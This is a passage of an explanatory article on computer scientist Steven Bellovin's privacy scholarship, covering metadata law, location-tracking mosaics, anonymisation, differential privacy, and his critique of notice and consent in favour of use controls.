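# Steven Bellovin on privacy, data collection and accountability for automated decisions

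## Who Steven Bellovin is and the privacy rules he inherited

Steven M. Bellovin is an American computer scientist who became known for his work in network security and later turned to privacy law. He has held technical posts at two US government bodies. His law review articles, public comments and reports deal mainly with how much communications records and location data reveal about people, whether asking for consent still protects anyone, and how a person can challenge decisions or evidence produced by software.

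Bellovin joined Bell Labs in 1982, straight after his doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. As a student there, he had helped Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis create Netnews, an early system of online discussion groups better known as Usenet. According to his curriculum vitae, he stayed at Bell Labs and then AT&T Labs until 2004. He worked on firewalls, routing security and cryptographic protocols, and on how protocols fail. Security engineers assume that someone will eventually break in, so they consider what an intruder would find. Bellovin's later writing on privacy applies this reasoning to personal data, on the grounds that nobody can steal or misuse records that were never kept.

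Bellovin taught computer science at Columbia University from 2005 to 2025 and was also affiliated with its law school for the last eight of those years. He has retired from Columbia and is now a senior affiliate scholar at Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law and Policy, as he notes in his short web biography, *Steven M. Bellovin*.

### Two government posts

Bellovin became Chief Technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, on 4 September 2012. The FTC (2012) announced that he would "advise the agency on evolving technology and policy issues". He wrote on his blog in August 2012 that he would return to academia in a year, and his curriculum vitae dates the job to 2012–2013. The job carries influence but no vote, and the commissioners decide whom to pursue. Benton Institute's *Acting FTC Chairman Ohlhausen Appoints Neil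 Chilson as Acting Chief Technologist* describes similar duties for a later holder, who was to advise the chair and the Commission on the technical side of enforcement cases and on policy recommendations.

His second post was at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews whether the federal government's counterterrorism work adequately protects privacy and civil liberties. Congress set it up as an independent agency in a 2007 law, with five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to Columbia Engineering's *Bellovin Named First Technology Scholar by Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. It needs three active members for a quorum, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2025). In July 2013, before his appointment, Bellovin sent the board a submission on the technical issues in two surveillance programs,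 known as Section 215 and Section 702 after their statutory sections. Waxman (2016), in *Bellovin Appointed Technology Scholar to PCLOB*, dates the appointment to February 2016, and Bellovin has said that he spent a year there.

Bellovin (2018) wrote in *Ed Felten to be Named as a PCLOB Board Member* that his task in this role was "very explicitly not to set or opine on policy". He studied the technology, told the staff and the board what he thought it implied, and left the decisions to them. He was responding to the news that Ed Felten, his predecessor at the FTC, would join the board as a full member. Bellovin was delighted, because he had argued for years that policymaking bodies should include technologists.

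The Trump administration removed all three Democratic members of the board in early 2025, which left one member, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Watching the Watchers*. The board's independence was still in dispute in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still pressing for a ruling against two of those firings.

### The work with Susan Landau, and the case for knowing both fields

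Bellovin writes much of his policy work with others, most often Susan Landau, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, and Matt Blaze, a computer scientist. The three shared a lifetime achievement award from Usenix, a computing association, in 2023. In "Bugs in Our Pockets" (2024), Bellovin, Landau and twelve co-authors examined the risks of client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device inspects messages or photos before they are encrypted. In January 2026, Landau, Blaze and Bellovin argued in Lawfare, a site on national security law, that the UK's plan for electronic eavesdropping poses cybersecurity risks.

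Bellovin's partnership with Landau makes it easy to give him too much of the credit. He alone wrote the attack on notice and consent, in public comments in 2018 and a law review article in 2025. He wrote the main article on internet metadata with Blaze, Landau and Stephanie Pell, and the one on defendants' access to source code with Blaze, Landau and Brian Owsley. Landau is the first-named author of the 2024 recommendations on automated government decisions. Bellovin wrote his articles on location tracking (2014) and synthetic data (2019) with colleagues other than Landau.

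*Computer Science and the Law* (2025), Bellovin's column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main US computing society, is about why a computer scientist should write for law reviews. He begins around 1993, with a bill for a standard wiretap interface in telephone switches, an update to copyright law, and the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read the traffic. Lawyers could attack the chip under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches. Engineers, including Bellovin, objected that such a complicated protocol would probably contain mistakes. Blaze confirmed this by showing how to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. A legislator who heard only the constitutional argument would have missed the technical problem.

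In other cases, he argues, the technical and legal questions are even harder to separate. US law protects the content of a phone call much more strongly than its metadata (who called whom, when, and for how long). Applying that rule to the internet requires knowing both how the network moves data and why judges drew the line. Three computer scientists and a former federal prosecutor took more than 100 pages to work out where the line can be drawn, and they concluded that in some cases it cannot be drawn at all.

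Bellovin's remedy is to educate people to understand technology, law, policy and ethics, and to keep up as these fields change. He concedes that few students can fit enough technical and non-technical courses into a degree. He supports his argument with anecdotes, including one about a corporate takeover that foundered because the lawyers did not understand how internet addresses reveal location. The anecdotes make a good case that ignorance does harm, but a weaker one that the solution is to train the same person in both areas. His best-known legal articles suggest an easier solution, since he wrote them in teams that combined technical and legal expertise.

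### From Westin to the 1973 principles

The rules that Bellovin criticises date from the first widespread worries about computers. An older approach began in 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by cameras and gossip columns, proposed that people should be able to sue over invasions of a right "to be let alone". But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and by the 1960s governments and businesses were moving their files on whole populations from paper to punchcards and magnetic tape. Lawyers began to look for rules that would govern the files themselves.

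The most influential of these thinkers was Alan Westin, whose *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) grew largely out of the work of a New York City bar committee. Bellovin retells the history in *Comments of Prof. Steven M. Bellovin* (2018), which he filed with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. Westin defined privacy as the claim of people to determine for themselves "when, how, and to what extent" others learn about them. The need for consent follows almost automatically from this definition, because if privacy is control over disclosure, any disclosure I haven't agreed to violates my privacy, even if it does no other harm.

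Westin also held that a person who agrees to tell something to one organisation for one purpose has not agreed to its circulation or to any other use. What a student confides to a professor should not be put in the student's file without permission. A life insurer that wants to pass on a customer's details in identifiable form should tell the customer about the new use and get consent again.

In 1967, the law professor Arthur Miller told a Senate subcommittee considering a proposed federal data centre not to rely too heavily on consent, "what too often is viewed as a universal solvent". He argued that few citizens would pay much attention to a consent form, and that a form spelling out every consequence would be too complex for them to follow. In many cases the agreement would also be coerced, because the government would make it a condition of applying for a job, contract or subsidy. Miller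 put more trust in letting people see their files and dispute the contents, perhaps by posting them a printout once a year, although he admitted that this would be expensive and cause some petty squabbles.

Both men's ideas fed into a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*. It contained five rules, now known as the Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs):

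1. Nobody may run a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must have a way to learn what a record contains about them and how the holder uses it.
3. People must have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
4. People must have a way to correct or amend a record about them.
5. Any organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on identifiable personal records must make sure the data are reliable enough for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

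The third rule is Westin's, and the second and fourth are close to what Miller wanted. Bellovin traces all modern privacy regulation to this list, from the US Privacy Act of 1974 to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. He thinks the principles no longer work.

### Notice and consent, and the data it covers

The principles reached American business in a much reduced form. The Privacy Act binds the federal government, and separate statutes apply similar rules to particular fields, such as student records and health data. For most other companies, the rule in practice became notice and consent, under which an organisation may collect and use personal data if it discloses its practices and the person agrees. The notice is the privacy policy on a website. A California law of 2004 made these policies nearly universal, because few companies can ignore California. People may agree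 by clicking or simply by continuing to use the site.

In *Privacy*, an undated set of lecture slides, Bellovin stresses that this falls far short of the 1973 list. No general US rule required a company's privacy policy to follow the FIPPs, and a policy that announced unlimited collection for any use would have been legal. State privacy laws, especially California's, have since narrowed that freedom in places, but the arrangement still relies mainly on disclosure. Westin's requirement of fresh consent for each new purpose largely disappears if the first notice is broad enough.

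Most of these rules also apply only to personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that names a person or can be tied to one. Names, street addresses and social security numbers are clear examples. By Bellovin's count, four of the five principles explicitly refer to records about individuals, so the scheme's reach depends on what counts as identifiable. A navigation app may never ask for a home address, but its location log can show the place a phone leaves every morning and returns to every evening, which is probably its owner's home. In his comments, Bellovin leaves open whether such a log counts as PII.

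### What the FTC can enforce

If a company breaks its own privacy policy, the FTC is the agency most likely to act. Its authority comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general consumer protection law that forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception is the easier of the two to apply, because a company that promises not to sell its customers' data and then sells it has misled those customers. The FTC has also treated broken promises about data security as deceptive.

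A practice can be unfair even if the company broke no promise, but it must be one that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". The statute also requires that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh it. Financial loss and risks to health or safety usually count as substantial, while trivial, speculative or emotional harm usually does not. Suppose a company lets advertisers see which illnesses its users read about, and its policy never ruled this out. The users may be mortified, but the FTC has a weak case unless someone can point to a recognised kind of loss. Bellovin finds this standard inadequate. His 2018 comments present the injury requirement as a general limit on the agency's power, which overstates it a little, because the requirement applies only to unfairness. His own slides note that a harm too subjective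 to count as unfair may still fall under deception.

The FTC has held that a company's failure to take "reasonable and appropriate" security measures is also unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld that approach in 2015 in a case against the Wyndham hotel group. As of 2018, however, the agency had issued no regulation defining those measures, so companies had to infer the standard from past cases. The commissioners who bring such cases have also lost their protection from dismissal. In a dispute concerning the FTC, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*.

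### How machine learning finds patterns

The 1973 report was written for files that a clerk could look up. Machine learning, the technique behind most of what people now call artificial intelligence, uses data differently. Engineers give a program a large collection of examples, called the training data, and the program adjusts itself until it captures regularities in them. It then applies those regularities to new cases. For example, if most people who enjoyed two particular films also enjoyed a third, the system will suggest the third to the next person who liked the first two. The suggestion comes from the algorithm and the training data together, not from a rule that a programmer wrote about those films.

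Bellovin's slides distinguish supervised from unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, people label the examples beforehand, and the program works out which labeled examples a new item most resembles. In unsupervised learning, the program sorts unlabeled items into clusters by similarity.

His usual example is the retailer Target, which wanted to reach expectant parents early because pregnancy is one of the few times when shoppers change their habits. Target could recognise new parents when they suddenly started buying products such as nappies. It used machine learning to find what those customers had tended to buy in the preceding months, then sent advertisements for baby products to other customers with similar purchases. The method became famous after Target identified a teenage girl as pregnant before her parents knew.

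The girl had not told Target that she was pregnant. Target inferred it from ordinary purchases. The pattern linking those purchases to pregnancy came from other customers' records, so she could not have prevented the inference by correcting an entry in her own. Bellovin asks in the slides whether a company "knows" something an algorithm has inferred this way, and whether a wrong guess harms privacy more or less than a right one.

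## What metadata, location records and anonymised data reveal

Target inferred from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant. Police can draw similarly revealing inferences from call logs, web traffic and phone location records. US law took shape when such records revealed much less. It distinguishes what people say from whom they contact, a single sighting from weeks of tracking, and named records from anonymous ones. Bellovin and his co-authors argue that technology has undermined all of these distinctions.

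### Why the law separates content from metadata

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), investigators recorded a man's calls with a listening device on the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search that required a warrant. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police collected only the numbers a man dialled. The Court held that this was not a search, because he had voluntarily given the numbers to the phone company and they did not reveal what anyone said. *United States v. Miller* (1976) had already applied similar reasoning to bank records. *Miller* and *Smith* established the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company or another person.

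Congress wrote the same distinction into law. To intercept the content of a call, police must show a judge probable cause and meet several other conditions. To collect metadata with a pen register, originally a device that recorded dialled numbers, they only have to certify that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. The Justice Department has read the pen register law as covering almost all non-content information in internet communications.

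The distinction suited the telephone network of 1979, where customers could do little but dial, talk or answer. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2016), in *It's Too Complicated*, argue that it does not suit the internet, which sends data in packets built like nested envelopes. One envelope carries IP addresses, the numbers that identify the sending and receiving computers. A second envelope inside it carries information the two computers use to manage their connection. The innermost holds the email or web request itself. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, need to read only the IP addresses.

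The article introduces three terms. Communicative content is the meaning of a message, which wiretap law already protects. Architectural content is any data that a given point in the network carries without examining, even if it means nothing to a person. Architectural metadata is information intended for a particular layer of the network to use. The same data can be metadata at one layer and content at another, so its legal status may depend on where the police collect it. According to the article, these labels alone do not determine what the Constitution protects.

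### One web request

Suppose a woman searches Google for "what is metadata" and clicks on the Wikipedia article in the results. Her search terms are clearly content, since she typed them as a message to Google. When the authors examined the link, which looked as if it led to Wikipedia, it led back to Google, which logged the click and then redirected the browser. Google therefore received the full address of an article she thought she was requesting from Wikipedia alone.

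That address consists mainly of a host name, which identifies the website, and a path, which identifies the page. Her browser converts the host name into an IP address, ordinary addressing information that every router along the way must read. But the browser also sends the host name inside the request, because one machine may host many websites and must select the right one. For the network, that copy of the host name is content. If a hosting company runs the machine for several customers, the company reads the name as a third party. If the website's owner runs its own machine, there may be no third party. The woman cannot tell which arrangement applies, and it may change when the hosting company moves its customers around.

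The authors argue that a URL's path is always communicative content because it shows what the user asked to read. They conclude that police need a wiretap order to collect it in transit. Once Google has stored it, the law is less clear. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment protects emails held by an internet provider, but it likened the provider to a post office, a mere intermediary, whereas Google uses the clicks it records.

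The port number tells the receiving computer whether a packet is meant for its web service or its mail service. It sits in the second envelope, so routers don't need it. Some internet providers record it anyway to monitor traffic, and the equipment behind most public Wi-Fi has to read and rewrite it. As a result, a third party holds information that the user never knowingly gave to anyone.

Encryption has since made part of this less pressing because it hides the URL path from everyone between the browser and the website, but the companies at either end can still read and keep it.

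### Can courts still tell the two apart?

Metadata sometimes reveals content. Internet calling software compresses speech, and different sounds compress to different sizes. Researchers have used the sizes of encrypted packets to identify the language of a call and, under some conditions, to recover parts of the conversation. Bellovin and colleagues also cite a patent application for a television box that listens to the room and picks advertisements based on what it hears. Anyone who could see which advertiser the box contacted might guess what the people in the room were doing.

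These examples make a strong case for giving metadata more protection, but a court could do that and still keep the distinction between content and metadata. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, proposed classifying as content any data that can reveal the text or subject of a communication. He thought trying to abolish the distinction would be "quixotic". Bellovin and his co-authors reply that judges could not apply even a refined version consistently, because each protocol needs its own technical analysis.

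Their best evidence is an error by the Justice Department. Its manual told investigators that a pen register order covers the "From" line in an email header. But the "From" line that a reader sees is part of the message and therefore content. Mail servers deliver the message using a separate sender address outside it, and the two addresses need not match. If the department's specialists got this wrong, a magistrate with many applications to review will probably do no better. Yet the authors could identify the mistake exactly, and they offer judges further guidelines that they call "95% rules". The distinction between content and metadata has become too technical for courts to apply without help, which is a more modest conclusion than their claim that it has eroded "to the point of collapse".

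Courts have not readily accepted that data can change between content and dialling information as it travels. In 2016, the appeals court for foreign intelligence surveillance considered the digits a caller enters after a call connects, which might be another phone number or a bank password. A lawyer appointed to advise the court argued that all such digits are content from the phone company's point of view. The court disagreed and held that dialling information remains dialling information whoever is looking at it. Several lower courts had refused to let police collect any of these digits under the ordinary criminal statute.

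The article is more persuasive on whether people share their data voluntarily. It compares three ways of building a map application. The first stores all its maps on the phone and works out the route there, so no location leaves the device. Using GPS does not change this, because the receiver only listens to satellites. The second continually reports the phone's position to a company's server and receives maps in return. The third downloads a large area at once and reports only now and then. All three can look identical on the screen, and a company can switch designs without the user noticing. In *Smith*, the Court reasoned that callers knew the phone company received the numbers they dialed, partly because long-distance calls appeared on their bills, but map users get no bill listing the locations their phones have reported.

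The authors argue that the third-party doctrine no longer works for the internet, but they do not attack it in general. They ask Congress for new rules without drafting any. They do not cover intelligence law, which was the subject of Bellovin's 2013 submission to the PCLOB, or how much protection location data deserves.

### How much tracking makes a mosaic

Bellovin had already written about location data with a different group of co-authors. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had followed a suspect's car for four weeks with a GPS device. The Supreme Court ruled against them on the narrow ground that attaching the device was a physical intrusion, but five justices seemed willing to go further. One possible basis for doing so was the mosaic theory, the view that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search. An appeals court had given the example of a woman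 who visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a baby supply shop. Together, the visits suggest a pregnancy that neither would reveal alone.

The usual objection is that nobody can say when a mosaic is complete, so police cannot apply the rule in advance. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in *Jones* that no one had explained why four weeks was too long. Orin Kerr, a law professor, asked what standard courts should use and how to decide which observations to group together.

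In *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), Bellovin and three coauthors drew on machine learning to propose that a mosaic exists once the data allow sufficiently accurate predictions about things the police did not observe. His coauthors were Renée Hutchins, a Fourth Amendment scholar; Tony Jebara, a machine learning researcher; and Sebastian Zimmeck, a doctoral student who was also a lawyer.

An analyst would find that point by training a program on other people's location records, then plotting the accuracy of its predictions against the length of monitoring. If A(t) is the accuracy after t hours, the slope A′(t) measures how quickly the police are learning. Bellovin and his co-authors look at the second derivative, A″(t), which measures how quickly the slope is changing. They say the mosaic forms where the curve bends sharply upward, meaning that each extra hour has begun to reveal much more than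 the hours before it.

They illustrate the method with an invented curve, on which they place the mosaic at about 108 hours. The example is less clear than it looks, because the second derivative in their table is still growing when the table ends. Multiplied by 10,000, it rises from 0.61 at 96 hours to 0.80 at 108 and 0.97 at 120, and only the size of each increase has begun to shrink. They admit that the bend is difficult to define formally. A curve that climbed steadily to near-perfect accuracy might have no sharp bend, even though the police would end up knowing just as much.

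When Yaniv Altshuler and colleagues used real phone records to predict personal characteristics, the accuracy of some predictions jumped after a certain amount of time. This took about five days for identifying a person's partner and around 20 days for telling whether someone was born in the United States. For ethnicity, accuracy jumped after about five weeks and again after about 27. The threshold thus depends heavily on the characteristic being predicted. Bellovin and colleagues say that it also depends on the algorithm and the training data, and that it would need recalculating every few years as the technology improves.

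Bellovin nevertheless drew a "tentative line at about one week" in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, a June 2014 blog post replying to Kerr. He relied on two studies of how regularly people move. Chaoming Song and colleagues had calculated from the phone records of 45,000 people that movement is potentially 93% predictable, with little variation between people and no significant difference at weekends. Adam Sadilek and John Krumm had found that a person's location today is a good guide to their location exactly a week later. Bellovin wrote that the limit was "not firm" and that it needed experiments on legally interesting questions. Columbia Engineering's *Using Computers to Influence the Law* made a bolder claim, that a week of observation is enough for "a remarkably full picture" of a person's life.

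The studies do not support so strong a claim. They show that routines repeat weekly, which is a different finding from the bends in Altshuler's curves, and Song's team did not make any predictions. Predictability is also a poor measure of intrusion. Correctly predicting that someone will be at their office next Tuesday reveals almost nothing private, whereas one unpredictable visit to an abortion clinic may be the most sensitive entry in the whole record.

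Bellovin and his co-authors try to connect accuracy to privacy with a measure called l-diversity, which counts how many plausible values a sensitive fact could still have. If a program gives a probability p that a suspect stopped in San Francisco, l is 1/p, rounded down. A 40% probability gives an l of 2, and anything above 50% gives 1, meaning that the program's answer is more likely right than wrong. The calculation is simple enough for a court to use, but it does not determine which facts deserve protection or how much certainty is too much, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about the threshold. They have shown that combining records reveals new facts, but where to draw the constitutional line is still a matter of judgement.

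### Carpenter and Chatrie

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine because a phone is indispensable to modern life and its owner does not "share" the location in the ordinary sense. It held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left open whether the same was true of a shorter period. Seven days was also Bellovin's number, but the Court did not derive it from an accuracy curve.

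The shorter period came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to provide data on every phone in a given area rather than the records of a known suspect. Google was to supply data without names for all phones within 150 metres, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The police would then pick out some of these phones and receive two hours of their movements, inside and outside the area. Finally, Google would hand over names. It identified three people, including Okello Chatrie.

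On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that obtaining two hours of Google Location History data was a search, contrary to an earlier ruling by an appeals court panel. The data was more precise than the tower records in *Carpenter*. It placed a phone within about 20 metres and recorded its location an average of 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the tower records. The Court rejected the argument that a short extract should not count, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of the "quality or quantity" of information the government obtains. It found the argument especially weak because the police could choose their two hours from a database that covered everything. The Court also reasoned that users had not given up their privacy by turning the feature on, since Google had repeatedly prompted them to do so. Justice Elena Kagan compared location data to private emails, photographs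 and documents, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026).

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain geofence data, but it did not ban geofence warrants, as Macdonald (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*.

*Chatrie* supports Bellovin's view that location records are revealing and that people do not meaningfully volunteer them. It also makes his threshold unnecessary for these records. Under a one-week threshold, the police could have obtained two hours of Chatrie's records without a warrant, so the mosaic theory would have protected him less than the rule the Court adopted. A threshold might still matter for surveillance that does not use phone records, such as a network of street cameras. Government agencies have also avoided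 the warrant process by buying data from brokers, as Bellovin and his co-authors pointed out in 2014.

### Records without names

Google's first two batches of data in *Chatrie* were anonymous, but one of the trails led from the credit union towards a residential area, and a trail that ends at someone's house can soon be linked to that person. The log in Bellovin's navigation app example could identify its user in the same way, because it shows where the user lives.

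A common measure of anonymity is k-anonymity, which requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. Location records quickly fail this test. Suppose three people walk from Union Square to Washington Square in New York. Their records match, so k is 3. If one continues to the East Village, another to the West Village and the third to Little Italy, k falls to 1 for each. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested this on real cell tower records and found that four points were enough to single out 95% of people. An outsider still needs to attach a name to the unique trail, but knowing a few facts, such as where the person lives and works, will often be enough.

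Removing more detail makes the records safer but less useful. In *Privacy and Synthetic Datasets* (2019), Bellovin, Preetam Dutta and Nathan Reitinger considered synthetic data as an alternative. A model trained on the real records generates artificial ones that keep the dataset's statistical properties. A researcher could use these to study, say, how a disease varies with age without seeing any real patient's file.

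The artificial records can still leak personal information. A model may memorise an unusual patient, such as the only 90-year-old with a rare disease, and reproduce that person's details almost exactly. Someone who already knows a little about the patient may also be able to work out that the patient was in the original data. The three authors found that privacy statutes exaggerate the risk in some cases and overlook it in others. For example, a law that covers only names and other identifiers could treat a memorised medical record as harmless.

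They recommended combining synthetic data with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much one person's record can affect the probability of any result, with the limit set by a parameter, ε. When ε is 0.1, adding someone's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely. When ε is 1, it can make a result about 2.7 times as likely, which is a much weaker guarantee. A smaller ε generally means more noise and less accurate data. Bellovin and his co-authors considered synthetic data a valid alternative to releasing real records, though not a solution for every situation.

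Bellovin returned to this trade-off in a 2022 study of the US census with Miranda Christ and Sarah Radway. The Census Bureau had long protected people's privacy by swapping some records between places, but it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 count. Critics feared that the noise added by the new method would distort the figures for small minority groups. The researchers compared the two methods mathematically and on a demographic dataset, and simulated an attacker trying to re-identify people by linking records. They found that swapping had a similar accuracy problem. It concentrates on people who stand out, and its expected error is larger in places whose racial make-up differs more from that of the whole population. For minority groups, differential privacy was about as accurate as swapping and gave a stronger privacy guarantee. Swapping also left minorities with a disproportionate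 share of the privacy risk.

Differential privacy would not have helped the girl whom Target identified as pregnant. It limits what a model can reveal about the people whose records were used to build it, but the pattern Target applied to her would have been almost the same without her record.

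## Why he rejects notice and consent, and what could replace it

A privacy policy would not have protected the Target customer either. It might have said that Target analysed purchases to personalise its advertising, and she might have agreed without realising that this could reveal a pregnancy. In his 2018 comments to the US Commerce Department, Bellovin argued that such failures are now normal and that notice and consent is "fatally flawed". He returned to the subject in a law review article, *Rethinking Privacy Regulation* (2025).

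### What a person would have to know

Consent protects people only if they know who is collecting their data, what the terms are, where the data goes next and what it is used for. Bellovin argues that hardly anyone can know any of this.

People have never heard of many of the companies that collect their data. Data brokers compile records on people who have never dealt with them, and one of the largest, Acxiom, held information on about 700 million consumers. People once had to send Acxiom a social security number, a driver's licence number and a cheque for $5 to see even the part of their file that came from public documents. Between 2009 and mid-2012, no more than 342 people a year asked, and no more than 16 a year supplied enough information to get their file. Bellovin takes this as evidence that the public is unaware of the brokers, although the paperwork must also have put off some people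 who knew about them.

Privacy policies are too long to read. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading them would take each person 244 hours a year, time they valued at more than $3,500. That is 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. President Obama's science advisers wrote in a 2014 report, "Only in some fantasy world do users actually read these notices". People who do read them often learn little, because many policies say only that a company "may" collect information from unnamed partners.

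On many websites, even an expert can't tell which privacy policies apply, so notice can't rely on a few journalists or regulators to read the policies and expose the bad ones. The publisher of a news site usually leaves a space for an advertising company to fill, and that company may pass the request to another, which may pass it on again. Firms that bid for the space and lose can still learn something about the visitor. In 2018, the New York Times warned in its privacy policy that it had no control over its advertisers' tracking. When a fraudulent ad appeared on Vox Media's sites, the company's specialists took about an hour to find the source, and whoever was behind it kept getting back in all week. Ordinary readers have none of those specialists' tools. This is the most damaging of Bellovin's premises for notice and consent, because readers couldn't solve the problem even if they were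 diligent.

Even someone who traced every company would struggle to say what the data was for. When a person searches for a restaurant by name, Google uses their approximate location to show the nearest one, as they want, but the same information can go into an advertising profile. Consenting to one of these uses means little when the same database serves both.

### Tracing a result to a record

Bellovin argues that machine learning makes the problem worse because the correlations its algorithms find come without explanations. Nobody can then determine what in a person's record produced a given result, so it is "impossible to assert or deny" that a particular piece of data was used for some purpose.

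This claim is too strong. An analyst at Target could remove one purchase from a customer's record, run the model again and see whether the prediction changed. Some simple models assign each input a weight that people can inspect. A company that never gave its model a customer's age can also truthfully deny having used it.

Working out which training records shaped the model is harder. The direct test is to train it again without one record and compare the results, but repeating this for every record in a large system would take far too much computing. Researchers therefore estimate the effect with influence functions. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, instead searches a language model's training data for passages that match its output word for word. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the output. Often no single record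 matters much, as with Target's pregnancy pattern. Bellovin's premise holds in a weaker form. People can sometimes trace a result, but rarely in a way that would help a customer decide whether to consent.

People who later withdraw their consent face the same difficulty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* points out that it is unclear what withdrawal would achieve once a company has trained a model on the data.

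The FTC has avoided having to trace which record influenced which result by making companies delete whole models. The agency said Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

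Deletion is a blunt remedy, and it is harder to apply once other companies have built products on the model. Christina Lee's 2025 paper for the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC) considers when deletion is appropriate, given how many parties contribute to an AI system. The Everalbum case also shows that notices have some value even if users never read them, because the FTC could hold the company to what it had told its users.

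### Controlling use instead of collection

Bellovin's preferred alternative, at least until someone finds a better one, is use controls, which are rules on what data may be used for rather than who may collect it. He described a similar idea in his 2008 *Clear Text* column, where a customer could accept film recommendations but forbid the company to target ads with the same data.

Landau (2015) explained why the idea was gaining attention. Notice makes little sense when companies gather data in many tiny amounts, and people face too many complicated decisions for consent to be realistic. The president's science advisers had similarly recommended in 2014 that policymakers focus more on how data is used and less on its collection, but they did not say how this would work. Bellovin tried to fill in the details and found four difficulties.

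Someone has to decide what counts as a use. Each new advertising campaign is surely not a separate use, but a salesman at the door is much more intrusive than an online ad, even if both rely on the same data. Companies would want broad categories, while privacy-conscious people would want narrow ones.

Bellovin notes that narrow categories create a privacy problem of their own. Twenty-four yes-or-no categories allow 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations of settings. If the roughly 340 million people in the United States were spread evenly across them, only about 20 would share each combination, and a postcode would probably be enough to tell those 20 apart. In reality, most people would keep the default settings, so the people who cared most about privacy and chose their settings carefully would be easier to identify. Offering a few preset bundles would reduce the risk but give people less control.

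It is also unclear who should give permission. A government agency could, but Bellovin doubts that Americans would accept this. Asking each person is difficult when the data is old. In one study, researchers linked cases of Alzheimer's disease to an aptitude test that about half a million American teenagers had taken in 1960. They could find only 38% of the test-takers, even with records from 50th high school reunions. They did not ask for individual consent, because an ethics board had waived the requirement.

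The third difficulty is that data can be misused after it is collected. Bellovin's maxim is "Data that does not exist cannot be abused." During the Second World War, the US government used census data to help intern Japanese Americans. No permission setting would have stopped that, and hackers ignore the rules too.

The maxim fits awkwardly with his proposal, since it is an argument for collecting less, while use controls let companies collect data and then restrict what they do with it. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law scholar quoted in O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices*, warned that if businesses face no limits on collection and decide for themselves which uses are harmful, they will collect everything and do what they like with it. Bellovin would not let businesses define the categories, which answers the objection about who decides what is harmful. The objection to unlimited collection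 still stands, especially as he concedes that auditing compliance would be hard. It may be harder than he assumed, since Mihailis Diamantis and colleagues argue in another paper listed by PLSC that firms often do not know their own data practices.

The last difficulty is constitutional. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The Court reasoned that limits on how people may use information they possess implicate their right to speak. Bellovin concludes that, if companies may lawfully collect data, the ruling "would appear to doom any mandatory limits" on how they use it.

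That reading is too broad, because a law that raises free speech concerns can still be upheld if the government justifies it. Vermont had singled out marketing while allowing other uses of the same records, and the Court suggested that a more general confidentiality law might be treated differently. The United States already has mandatory limits on data use, such as the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic data. But advertising, the use that worries Bellovin most, is the one closest to the Vermont case.

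To get around *Sorrell*, he would make the limits voluntary. People would hand over data only to companies that promised to respect their choices, and the FTC could treat a broken promise as deceptive. A committee, possibly under the FTC, would define the categories. Each choice would apply to the data wherever it went, so someone could refuse marketing emails once instead of on every site. They could perhaps do this through a central registry like the one Americans use to block sales calls. This would be simpler than the present system but would still depend on consent.

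### Fallbacks and rival proposals

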